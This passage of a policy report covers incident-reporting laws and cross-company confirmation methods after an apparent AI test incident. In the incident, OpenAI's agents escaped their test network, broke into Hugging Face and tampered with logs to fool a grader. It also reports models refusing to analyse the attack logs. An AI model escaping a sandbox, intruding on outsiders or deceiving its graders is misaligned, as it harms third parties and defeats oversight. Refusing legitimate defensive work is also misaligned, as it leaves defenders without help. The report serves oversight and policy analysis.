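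Employers in Europe generally have to tell staff what they monitor and why. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether he had received advance notice of the monitoring. The court allowed an exception in *López Ribalda v. Spain* (2019), accepting hidden cameras that a supermarket had used for ten days after suspecting serious theft. New York requires employers to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring.

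These duties help an analyst who finds an unknown monitoring program, because the employer should have a notice or policy to check it against. The Spanish case shows why a missing notice doesn't prove that the program is spyware. Employers owe the notice to their staff, so an outside company that sees the program's traffic can't demand it.

### When a developer's own test harms someone

Breach-notification laws generally require the organisation that lost the data to report the breach. Under the GDPR, a company that controls personal data has to report most breaches to its regulator within 72 hours of learning of them. The law doesn't require whoever caused the breach to come forward. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the public themselves.

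California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Most of the definition requires deaths, injuries or a catastrophe, and a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in was far below that threshold.

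One part of the definition requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents tampered with logs, mostly to fool a grader, in a test of hacking rather than deception. Lawyers could disagree about whether the grader was a control and whether the risk had increased enough. Even if a report had been required, it would have gone to the state, which keeps these reports out of public records and publishes only anonymised summaries.

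The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model. These rules are closer to the July case, but it is less clear how the duty applies to a model that its developer has not yet put on sale.

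US lawmakers responded to the break-in with a bill that might not cover it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI came forward. The posted text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to be able to shut down their models and to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. These incidents include ten deaths or $100 million in damage, a model hiding its actions from monitoring, and loss of control, but only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

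How far this exclusion reaches depends on two terms. The bill defines red-teaming as structured testing in "a controlled environment". Agents that have broken out of their test network are arguably no longer in one, so the exclusion might not cover their attack on Hugging Face. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could say that ExploitGym qualifies. The same uncertainty would apply to Irregular's exercises, in which internet access was open by mistake. The draft is dated 13 July, before Hugging Face had disclosed anything, so the exclusion was probably not written with this case in mind.

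A second limit is that the bill covers systems offered to third parties, while the break-in involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

The bill would do little for a company whose systems an agent had entered. Developers' non-public reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, and when the department ordered a shutdown, the developer would have to notify its operators and users but not the victims. The most useful provision for an investigator is the duty to preserve the model's weights and telemetry after a shutdown order. An amendment could solve most of the testing problem by counting any event that reaches a system whose owner had not agreed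 to the test.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could check whether staff compare an alert with a test's permitted targets. Neither deadline requires a company to tell a victim what happened.

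Signatories to the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November promise to share alerts about serious incidents, but the call sets no deadlines. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google, Meta or the US government.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Binding? | Who receives the information |
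|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR breach notice | In force | Yes, on the organisation that controls the data | Privacy regulator, and the people affected if the risk to them is high |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Yes, on developers of the largest models | State emergency office |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models in force | Yes, though the code with the five-day limit is voluntary | The Commission's AI Office |
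| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | No | Homeland Security, if it passes |
| White House accord | Deadlines in December and January | No | Outside auditors |
| Paris Call | Signed in November | No | Those who share alerts, with no deadline |

Federal law could still weaken the state rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would have barred states from adding new duties on incident reporting. In November, one of its sponsors proposed keeping state laws that give people stronger protection.

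Public incident databases don't fill the gap. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry titled *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users*, whose summary correctly presents the marker as an allegation. But the AI-generated explanation beneath it describes a different case, in which an employee was harmed by a boss's reliance on AI projections. An analyst who looked up the marker there would have to go back to the original reports.

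### Confirming an activity between companies

None of these rules gives a company under attack a quick way to ask a vendor whether the attacking agent belongs to that vendor. Vendors could set one up without waiting for a new law, starting with a contact point whose staff can search test records and stop a run. A security mailbox alone would be too slow. Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, for example, promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on Friday 17 July, and the two companies found the connection on Monday 20 July. Under a three-day limit like Anthropic's, a report sent that Friday might not have been acknowledged until Wednesday 22 July.

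The same contact could help investigators whom a vendor's safeguards have blocked. DeepLearning.AI reports that Claude Opus and Fable refused to analyse Hugging Face's attack logs, though Hugging Face's own disclosure does not name the models. The Record reports that OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access without such safeguards. A duty officer could arrange this access during an incident, after calling the company back on a number from its official website.

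Staff at a contact point can only help if the two companies' records share some detail. In the July break-in, that detail was the name of OpenAI's package server. Test operators could make records easier to match by giving each run its own login and its own label in machine names. An intruder could plant another company's label, so the companies should discuss a match before drawing conclusions from it.

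The companies may not want to show each other their full lists. They could exchange a hash of each item instead, but a computer can hash all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses and match the results to recover the originals. Private set intersection, a cryptographic method, avoids this by revealing only the items that both lists contain. It would be worth the effort for large or regular exchanges. In an emergency, two security teams could compare a dozen names over the phone under a promise of confidentiality.

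Advance notice of high-risk tests is harder to arrange. A hired tester can warn the client, and RFC 9511 lets scanners leave a description for whoever receives their probes, because both know whom they will contact. OpenAI did not expect its agents to contact anyone, so it could not have warned Hugging Face. A public calendar of hacking tests would reveal unreleased models and show intruders when to pass themselves off as a test.

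A sealed register would avoid most of this. Before a test, the developer would give a trusted body the test's dates, permitted targets, machine names and an emergency contact. The body would open the entry only when an incident matched it. The register would have worked for Hugging Face if the package server's name had been in it. It would not help when agents use only stolen accounts and machines, and thieves would want to steal it.

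Confidential confirmation looks the most practical of these ideas, provided that vendors treat their own activity differently from their customers'. If a victim asks whether an intrusion came from a vendor's own test, the vendor can confirm it without exposing a customer. The answer may reveal something about the vendor's research, but the victim can agree to keep that private for a while. Questions about a customer's agent are riskier, because a stalker, a competitor or a government could pose as a victim to find out who had used a service. In those cases, the vendor should preserve the logs, contact the customer and give out names only through a legal process.

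A vendor may not know what its own agents are doing, so when it denies involvement, it should list the tests and dates it searched and promise to search again if new evidence appears. It should also ask for details that a real victim would have, such as unpublished log entries, so that an intruder can't use the service to check whether anyone has noticed an attack.

Vendors can reasonably keep their detection rules secret, because published rules help abusers avoid them. They could still publish a list of the kinds of data their software reads and name a contact who can confirm whether an odd signal is genuine.
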